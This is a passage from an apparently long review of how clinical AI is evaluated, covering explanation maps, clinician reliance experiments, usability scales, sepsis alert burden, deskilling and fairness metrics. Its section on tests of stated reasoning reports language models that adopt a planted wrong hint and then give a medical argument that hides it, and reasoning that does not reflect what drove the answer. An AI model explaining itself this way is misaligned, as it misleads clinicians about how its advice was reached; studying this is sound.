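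They also compared two ways of drawing the maps. Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output, matched the lesions much better than Eigen-CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. Hospital staff could therefore see different explanations of the same prediction depending on which method the vendor chose. The demonstration did not test whether the maps were useful, which would require testing them with people.

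Most developers do no such testing. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review of 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer, of which 87% did not rigorously assess their explanations and 83% did not involve clinicians. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that when users do take part, researchers mostly measure understanding, trust and performance. Users can understand and trust an explanation even when it misrepresents how the model reached its output.

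### Tests of stated reasoning

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then redacted one step of the stated reasoning at a time and reran the question. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. This suggests that most steps were unnecessary, but the test may understate their role because a model can often reconstruct a missing step from the rest.

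The results of a second experiment are harder to dismiss. The researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for those choices, and the other two almost never did. Following a user's hint may be reasonable, but the explanation then gives a medical argument for a choice that came from the hint. The same could happen when a referral letter suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor might then take the model's repetition of the letter as a second opinion.

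Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models, most of them small or old. They edited questions in ways a doctor would notice, such as reversing a symptom, changing the patient's age or replacing "mild" with "severe". In one question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

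Across the 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could analyse, the text did not register the change and the answer stayed the same after 72.9% of the edits. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a doctor who kept the same answer would still mention that the patient was now 80 and not 8, and the models mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. Because a model might have taken the detail into account without repeating the word, the researchers also had a language model judge the texts by meaning, which changed the 72.9% figure to 74.3%.

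Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Deleting or altering steps in the reasoning left the typical model's accuracy unchanged, and so did asking for an answer without any reasoning. Training a model to reason at length did not solve the problem. Of the two models trained this way, HuatuoGPT-o1 ignored 80% of the edits, more than the average. A version of DeepSeek-R1 ignored only 51%, but in another 36% of cases its answer changed with no sign of the edit in the reasoning. Meditron-7B ignored the fewest edits, 26%, but its answer changed with no sign of the edit in the reasoning in about half of cases.

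Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not determine the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did determine the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful, because a doctor can check each claim against the chart and the guidelines. The results may not apply to current models or to open-ended cases. All the questions were multiple choice, which a model can often answer without reasoning. The study also did not store the reasoning of its three commercial models.

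### Experiments on clinicians

Even a faithful explanation helps only if clinicians make better decisions with it. In the best-known experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

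In the study described by AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), each clinician also saw three patients with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Accurate predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

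The heatmaps in the biased cases revealed the fault. Some highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians saw these heatmaps and still followed the model. To avoid this, they would have had to notice that the highlighted area was wrong, infer that the model was using age, and reject a prediction that might have seemed reasonable. A study with written cases cannot show how often this would happen on a ward, where clinicians have more information but less time.

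Imaging studies report more favourable results, but some of the benefit comes from the model's prediction and not the explanation. Of 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, 6 mixed results, 4 no effect and 1 a negative effect. In one study that the review classed as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

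Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In the only live deployment among the stronger studies, 45 emergency doctors received predictions with Grad-CAM maps, and their diagnoses did not change. Another of the stronger studies gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer system. More detail made the explanations harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic performance.

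Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where its classification was deliberately wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used designs intended to stop clinicians from following wrong output, one by adding deliberate friction and the other by presenting contrasting explanations. Ordinary heatmaps have no such feature, so these results do little to support them.

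Recent experiments with text show the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then separated the model's advice by whether it came with a supporting citation:

| | Without a citation | With a citation |
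|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations made physicians more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With citations, physicians gave 43 more correct answers per 100 cases in which they were wrong and the model was right, and 57 fewer per 100 cases in which they were right and the model was wrong. On these figures, citations improve overall accuracy only if the first kind of case is at least a third more common than the second. The advice with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole effect.

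*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Adding written explanations to a system's advice raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The explanations made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right, so appropriate reliance probably improved only because the advice was usually correct.

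Explanations helped in some studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports who had made a mistake sometimes corrected it after seeing the explanation of a wrong prediction, so a poor argument can prompt people to reconsider. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, concludes that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but not in every study. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or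 understanding.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of explanation and the person using it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate when the explanation pointed to features of the patient's own image than when it showed typical examples. It also cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and experts not at all. But in skin-diagnosis experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more inclined to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. Depending more on advice raises both its possible benefit and its possible harm, so a hospital that offers explanations mainly to trainees should test those explanations with trainees, using cases the model gets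 wrong. Over-reliance also has causes unrelated to explanations, such as time pressure and screen design.

### Whether to require explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations do. An explanation of a single prediction is often too unreliable to show whether the prediction is right, and it can give false assurance. *To explain or not to explain?* summarises a related argument, that clinicians care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it. For example, a doctor who orders a blood test relies on the laboratory's quality control and seldom asks how the analyser works.

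The comparison with lithium in Cutillo and colleagues' 2020 white paper supports this position, since doctors trust the drug because of its record. But a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model can work well in one and badly in another. The comparison therefore justifies using an unexplained model only where someone keeps its record up to date. Cutillo and colleagues also warn that a clinician may not be able to act on an explainable output.

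Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects added explanations for a different reason. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that an explanation that matched a complex model completely would be the model itself. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which. She recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions, and argued that they are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are well structured and the inputs are meaningful.

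Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model illustrates the benefit of readability. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and if it had been a published points score, a doctor could have seen at once that it gave points for treatment she had already started. The model would have had to be published as well as readable, because a vendor can keep a simple model secret. Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, and no readable model can yet do the work of a language-model assistant. A hospital still has to test a points score on its own patients, because readability does not make a model valid.

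Other researchers defend added explanations for uses besides judging one prediction at the bedside. The most convincing use is finding errors during development. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that closer inspection of the intensive care model showed it relied on priests' visits, which would have caused wrong predictions wherever the pattern of visits differed. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, among other methods, to find the shortcuts in COVID-19 models. These findings are compatible with Jabbour's result because an analyst can examine a thousand maps, notice that they often highlight a text marker, and remove the marker to test whether the model relies on it, while a doctor has only one map and little time to assess it.

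Explanations used in this way also help when there are too few cases for validation to detect a problem. If a hospital has only 30 sepsis cases from one group of patients, the estimate of the model's sensitivity in that group is too imprecise to reveal a moderate fault. An analyst who sees that the model relies on something recorded differently for that group has a reason to investigate before more cases accumulate. The analyst still needs data to test whether those patients are worse off.

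Explanations may also help people to contest a decision or understand their care. A patient whom a model ranks as low priority can object more effectively if she knows that the ranking used an out-of-date diagnosis. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of tools for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in which explanations of individual risk factors helped clinicians interpret the output and discuss it with patients. It describes explanations as especially important in poorer countries, where doctors often cannot order another test to check the model. For the same reason, those doctors are the least protected if an explanation is wrong. Contesting a decision and understanding care both depend on faithful explanations, because a patient who receives an unfaithful one may correct an entry in her record that did not affect her ranking.

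Radiologists' views contain some of this disagreement. Ketabi and colleagues surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees at hospitals linked to one university. Forty-two of the 46 called explainability a prerequisite for trusting machine learning, but most also said that a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Both answers can hold if respondents would use a tool they did not fully trust, as long as it performed well enough. Respondents may also have said they wanted explanations only because the survey asked about them, and the sample was small.

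Survey respondents put performance first when judging a model's output, followed by the model's confidence and then the quality of its explanations. Seventy-eight percent considered external validation crucial, and 74% said the same of tests on new patients as they arrive. If a model contradicted their own diagnosis, however, 26 of the 46 would look at its explanation before deciding. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations failed to protect clinicians in this situation, so anyone selling an explanation for this purpose should have to show that it helps users reject wrong predictions.

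## Usability, alert burden and over-reliance

Usability concerns whether staff can do their work with the whole system, including its scores, explanations, buttons and alerts. ISO 9241-11, the international usability standard, defines it much as Cutillo and colleagues' white paper does, in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but ties these to specified users in a specified context of use. Context matters because a screen that suits a pharmacist at a desk may not suit a nurse looking after six patients.

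### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

Effectiveness is how completely and accurately users reach their goal. To measure it, evaluators give nurses or doctors a task, such as finding out why a patient's sepsis score rose, and count how many complete it correctly. They also record use errors, such as opening the wrong patient's alert. A use error is an action or omission that leads to a result the user or the manufacturer did not intend.

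Efficiency is the time and effort a task takes. Evaluators time the task, count clicks, and often ask users to fill in a workload scale. The best-known scale is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

The usual measure of satisfaction is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986. It has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. With x as the rating for each statement:

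SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (x − 1) over the odd statements + sum of (5 − x) over the even ones]

Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. A user who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one earns 3 out of 4 points on each, for a score of 75. Someone who answers 4 to everything without reading scores 50. The average across many kinds of product is about 68.

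Researchers often use the scale loosely. Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) applied it to their own online tool for predicting whether tongue cancer will return. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* reworded the statements and reported answers to individual items instead of the total, so readers cannot compare the results with those for other tools. Eleven people responded, eight of them researchers. About 82% did not find the tool cumbersome, but 36% had little confidence in using it.

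A system can do well on one part of usability and worse on another. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that displays possible diagnoses as it listens to a consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, but the doctors rated it highly for usefulness and satisfaction. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the doctors could not look anything up in either condition. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

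### What medical-device usability testing misses

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to describe who will use a device and where, identify use errors that could hurt someone, and design the interface to prevent them. They test early versions with users and finish with a summative evaluation, in which representative users work through the scenarios where an error could cause harm.

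Usability tests are small. The FDA's guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. If one user in ten makes a certain error, the chance that at least one of 15 will make it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For an error that one user in 50 makes, the chance is only 26%.

The process works well for a device such as an infusion pump, where the right action is known beforehand and a nurse who enters ten times the dose has clearly made a mistake. With a machine-learning system, a nurse can read the alert correctly and follow its recommendation, and the patient can still be harmed because the recommendation was wrong. A manufacturer can include wrong advice in its test scenarios, but the standard does not specifically require it. A single test session also cannot show how people behave after months of nearly always correct advice, or when they receive their fiftieth alert of the week.

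### Alert burden

Alert burden is the number of alerts that clinicians must handle, usually judged against the number that are correct. It depends heavily on what counts as one alert. Tuttle and colleagues counted alerts in two ways when they tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals. The model ran silently, without local tuning, and they counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

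| | Once per hospitalisation | Once per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | The highest score of the stay, or of the eight hours before sepsis | The highest score of the past two hours, checked every hour |
| True alert | The score reached 25 in the eight hours before sepsis | Sepsis began within the next eight hours |
| False alert | The score reached 25 at any time in a stay without sepsis | No sepsis in the next eight hours |
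| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The last row gives the number of false alerts per true alert, calculated as (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. At the hospitalisation level, the model flagged about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, about eight of whom developed sepsis.

The PPV is lower in the hourly count because a high score can persist for hours. Suppose a patient scores above 25 for six hours on Monday and four hours on Wednesday, and then develops sepsis. The count per hospitalisation includes only one true alert, while the hourly count includes roughly four true alerts from Wednesday and six false ones from Monday. A patient who scores above 25 for 20 hours but never develops sepsis adds one false alert to the count per hospitalisation and about 20 to the hourly count. The hourly PPV is also lower because sepsis began within 12 hours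 of admission in 72% of the sepsis cases, so a high score on the second day was seldom followed by sepsis within eight hours.

The AUROC falls because the first count takes the highest score from an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis but from the whole stay for everyone else. Stays without sepsis were often too short for a false alert (the median was 4.7 hours). The second count compares patients who are in hospital at the same hour, then averages over the hours. Most of the well patients have gone home after the first few hours, so the model then has to distinguish sepsis from other illnesses.

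A hospital that uses the score once per stay, for example to put patients on a watchlist, should look mainly at the first count. The second better reflects the experience of a nurse who has to respond each time. The gap may be smaller for a tuned model. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test of a locally trained version in which the AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it first appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think the drop was caused by early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis. Suppose an alert appears at 1 a.m. and the patient develops sepsis at 10 a.m. The alert counts as false because sepsis began more than eight hours later. The silence lasts until 9 a.m.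 and hides most of the alerts that would have counted as true. Patients who don't develop sepsis seldom trigger a first alert, so silencing removes few of their alerts.

The figure of 0.53 probably makes silencing look worse than it is. The nurse in the example did get a warning, though an early one, and the model's scores are the same whether or not the screen shows them. A hospital would learn more by counting the patients who developed sepsis during a silence and checking what staff had done after the first alert. Silencing does not improve accuracy. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were still false. A system could end the silence early if the score rose well above the level the nurse had dismissed, though neither study tested this.

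### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

How often clinicians agree with a system doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. One doctor accepts all 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80% of the time, but the first is right about all 100 patients and the second about only 68.

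A better method records the clinician's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the first answer already matches the advice reveal nothing about reliance, because the clinician has no reason to change. The remaining cases give two separate rates:

- **Use of correct advice:** of the cases in which the clinician was wrong and the system right, the share in which the clinician switched to the system's answer
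- **Resistance to wrong advice:** of the cases in which the clinician was right and the system wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the original answer

Ideally, physicians would accept a model's correct advice and resist its wrong advice close to 100% of the time. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* studied 46 physicians using a model that cites sources. They accepted correct advice in 64.3% of cases (110 of 171) and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% (31 of 48). They therefore made both mistakes at about the same rate, which the rise in their overall accuracy does not reveal. Resistance was much lower when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. This last finding is less certain, because it rests on 48 cases and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer. Physicians who already found the advice convincing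 may have judged its sources more generously.

Two other common measures need the same separation into right and wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

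A doctor who estimates a 10% risk, sees the system's estimate of 30% and settles on 25% has given the system's advice a weight of 0.75. That much weight is sensible if the system is usually right and the doctor is not, and harmful if the reverse is true.

When clinicians see advice from the start, they have no unaided answer to record, so researchers need a comparison group. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran their assistant in the background of consultations where doctors could not see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. Some cases mislead both doctors and software, so only the 17-point difference can count as over-reliance. The study included so few doctors that even this difference could be due to chance.

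When users accept a system's advice more often, their results can improve even if their judgement does not, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Even with the most informative screen, they correctly accepted or overrode the advice in 66.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of it.

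### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Training in the limits of AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

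If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice, or whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

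Experience gives some protection against over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Twelve of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

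Feedback does not quickly correct over-reliance. In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and doctors learned after every case whether the system's recommendation had been right, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

Under-reliance gets less attention, but it can keep a good system from improving decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access missed most of the possible benefit. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may not have known how to ask for it.

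None of these experiments took place during the care of real patients, and there is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that doctors were not copying its text wholesale. This does not show how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong, because a doctor can adopt a wrong diagnosis and write it up in her own words.

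### When the advice appears

The most common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first did about 9% better than the other group.

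This result is limited evidence against committing first, because the trial could not test the main reason for doing it. The model alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so agreeing with it usually helped. Physicians in the second group also pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and those answers seemed to influence an analysis that was meant to be independent. A second opinion is less useful if the first has influenced it, so the software should produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

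The clearest support for having people make their own judgment before seeing AI advice comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less susceptible to misleading advice. The paper also warns that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when the advice is right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found similar accuracy among junior specialists whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's advice, but the groups had only five and three people, so the study could have missed a large difference.

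Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the system's advice makes most sense where wrong advice is common or dangerous and the clinician has time. It also gives the hospital a record of first answers, from which it can calculate both reliance rates. This approach suits sepsis alerts less well, because they are meant to reach people who have not yet thought of sepsis.

Patients seem to prefer that doctors form their own judgement before consulting AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the decision less if the doctor's software suggested a diagnosis (5.00) than if it only highlighted features of the image (5.37). In a second experiment with 570 people, this difference appeared when the doctor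 looked at the image and the AI output together, but not when the doctor assessed the image alone first. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly in either experiment. The participants were members of the public, and real patients may care more about the result than about the order of the steps.

### The form of the advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that clinicians thought less for themselves when a system offered several options instead of one recommendation, the opposite of what some designers expect. They gave 228 US critical care physicians complex sepsis cases and a model that ranked 12 combinations of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. In records of 6,928 past patients, the model's choices had looked better overall than those of the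 treating doctors, but not in complex cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

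Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, mainly when the advice was poor. Neither reliance rate captures this, because adjusting a recommendation is not the same as accepting or rejecting it. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, while some who saw several options found them confusing.

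Only the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant, so the study does not show that a single recommendation is better than no advice. Physicians given a recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or poor, so some over-reliance remained.

### Who receives the alert, and links to the record

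Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse or a team huddle could screen sepsis alerts before anyone acts on them. At the Tufts hospitals, about 58 patients a day crossed the alert threshold and eight developed sepsis. If nurses checked all 58, dismissed 80% of the false alerts and passed on 95% of the true ones, doctors would receive about 18 alerts a day, of which about 44% would be correct. At five minutes each, the checks would take nearly five hours of nursing time a day across the three hospitals. Screening would therefore shift work from doctors to nurses, who would also dismiss a few real cases. The 80% and 95% are guesses, and a hospital would have to measure them, preferably by having a doctor review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

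Linking advice to the patient's own results should reduce over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, and a link that opens the lactate result behind an alert makes checking quick. However, the evidence on citations shows that a source can concern the right disease without supporting the advice, and linked results could have the same problem.

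*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* proposes, but did not test, that systems indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and flag answers for which the search found little. Bakumenko and colleagues also caution that developers can build such features before a clinical evaluation but need user studies to show that they are usable and useful. Those studies should include wrong advice with a convincing link, since Jabbour's experiment showed that clinicians can miss the sign of an error even when looking directly at it.

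### Skills after the AI is withdrawn

Clinicians who rely on a system for long enough may get worse at working without it. This matters when the system breaks down or the hospital suspends it, and also while it is running, because a doctor who has lost the skill cannot catch its mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera.

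A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), raised concern about over-reliance on AI. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

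Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
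| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, in an analysis that adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, which lies below the Norwegian confidence intervals for both the inexperienced doctors (0.79 to 1.34) and the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). Although the Norwegian study was small, a loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in either group unless a change in the patients hid it, and a smaller loss is possible. Fewer of the inexperienced doctors' patients had inflammatory bowel disease in the last phase than in the first (15% against 26%), and doctors found polyps less often in such patients, so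 this change could have hidden a loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

Okumura and colleagues reported the reverse of the Polish result, and an editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. The effect may depend on how long doctors use the software, how experienced they are, and whether they keep searching for themselves while it runs. None of these studies shows whether nurses who have worked with a sepsis alert for years still recognise sepsis without one. A hospital can check its own staff by scheduling some sessions without the AI and comparing the results over time, which also gives the staff practice.

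## Fairness measures, causes of unfairness and remedies

A model can perform well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Evaluators check for this by calculating the same measures for each group, such as women and men or older and younger patients, and comparing the results. They can make this comparison in several ways, each based on a different idea of fairness, and a model that passes one test will often fail another.

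### Five measures and the moral claim behind each

Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model by race. They counted each hospitalisation once and used an alert threshold of 25.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 20,029 | 4,015 |
| Sepsis cases | 775 | 77 |
| Incidence of sepsis | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 7% |
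| Sensitivity | 63% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 6% |
| PPV | 14% | 16% |

The false-positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis whom the system flags, or 100% minus the specificity. The share of patients flagged can be calculated from the other figures.

**Equal flagging rates**, also called statistical or demographic parity, mean that the system flags the same share of every group. This measure rests on the moral claim that groups should share equally in the consequences of being flagged, regardless of what the records show about their needs. The Epic model fails this test because it flags 17% of one group and 7% of the other. A perfect model would also fail, flagging 3.9% of White patients and 1.9% of Black patients. The measure therefore makes most sense when the evaluator believes that the groups' real needs are equal or that the recorded difference results from injustice.

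**Equal sensitivity**, or equal opportunity, is based on the claim that people who are ill have the same right to have their illness detected, whichever group they belong to. The Epic model comes close, with sensitivities of 63% and 60%, but the figure for Black patients is based on only 77 cases and could be off by 11 percentage points either way.

**Equal false-positive rates** protect people who are well, on the principle that no group should have more than its share of needless blood tests and antibiotics. White patients do worse on this measure, with a false-positive rate two and a half times as high.

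**Equal PPV** means an alert is equally good evidence of illness in every group. If one group's alerts are wrong more often, staff who respond to all alerts the same way will overtreat that group, or may learn to ignore its alerts.

**Equal calibration** requires a predicted risk to mean the same thing in every group, at every level of risk. If a model gives two patients a 20% risk, both should really have a 20% risk, so that a doctor who treats them alike is giving the same care to patients at the same risk. The Epic score meets this standard if patients with the same score develop sepsis equally often in each group.

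### Why the measures conflict

Three of these measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the incidence of the condition in a group. The true positives make up a share p × sensitivity of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the share of the group without the condition, 1 − p, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

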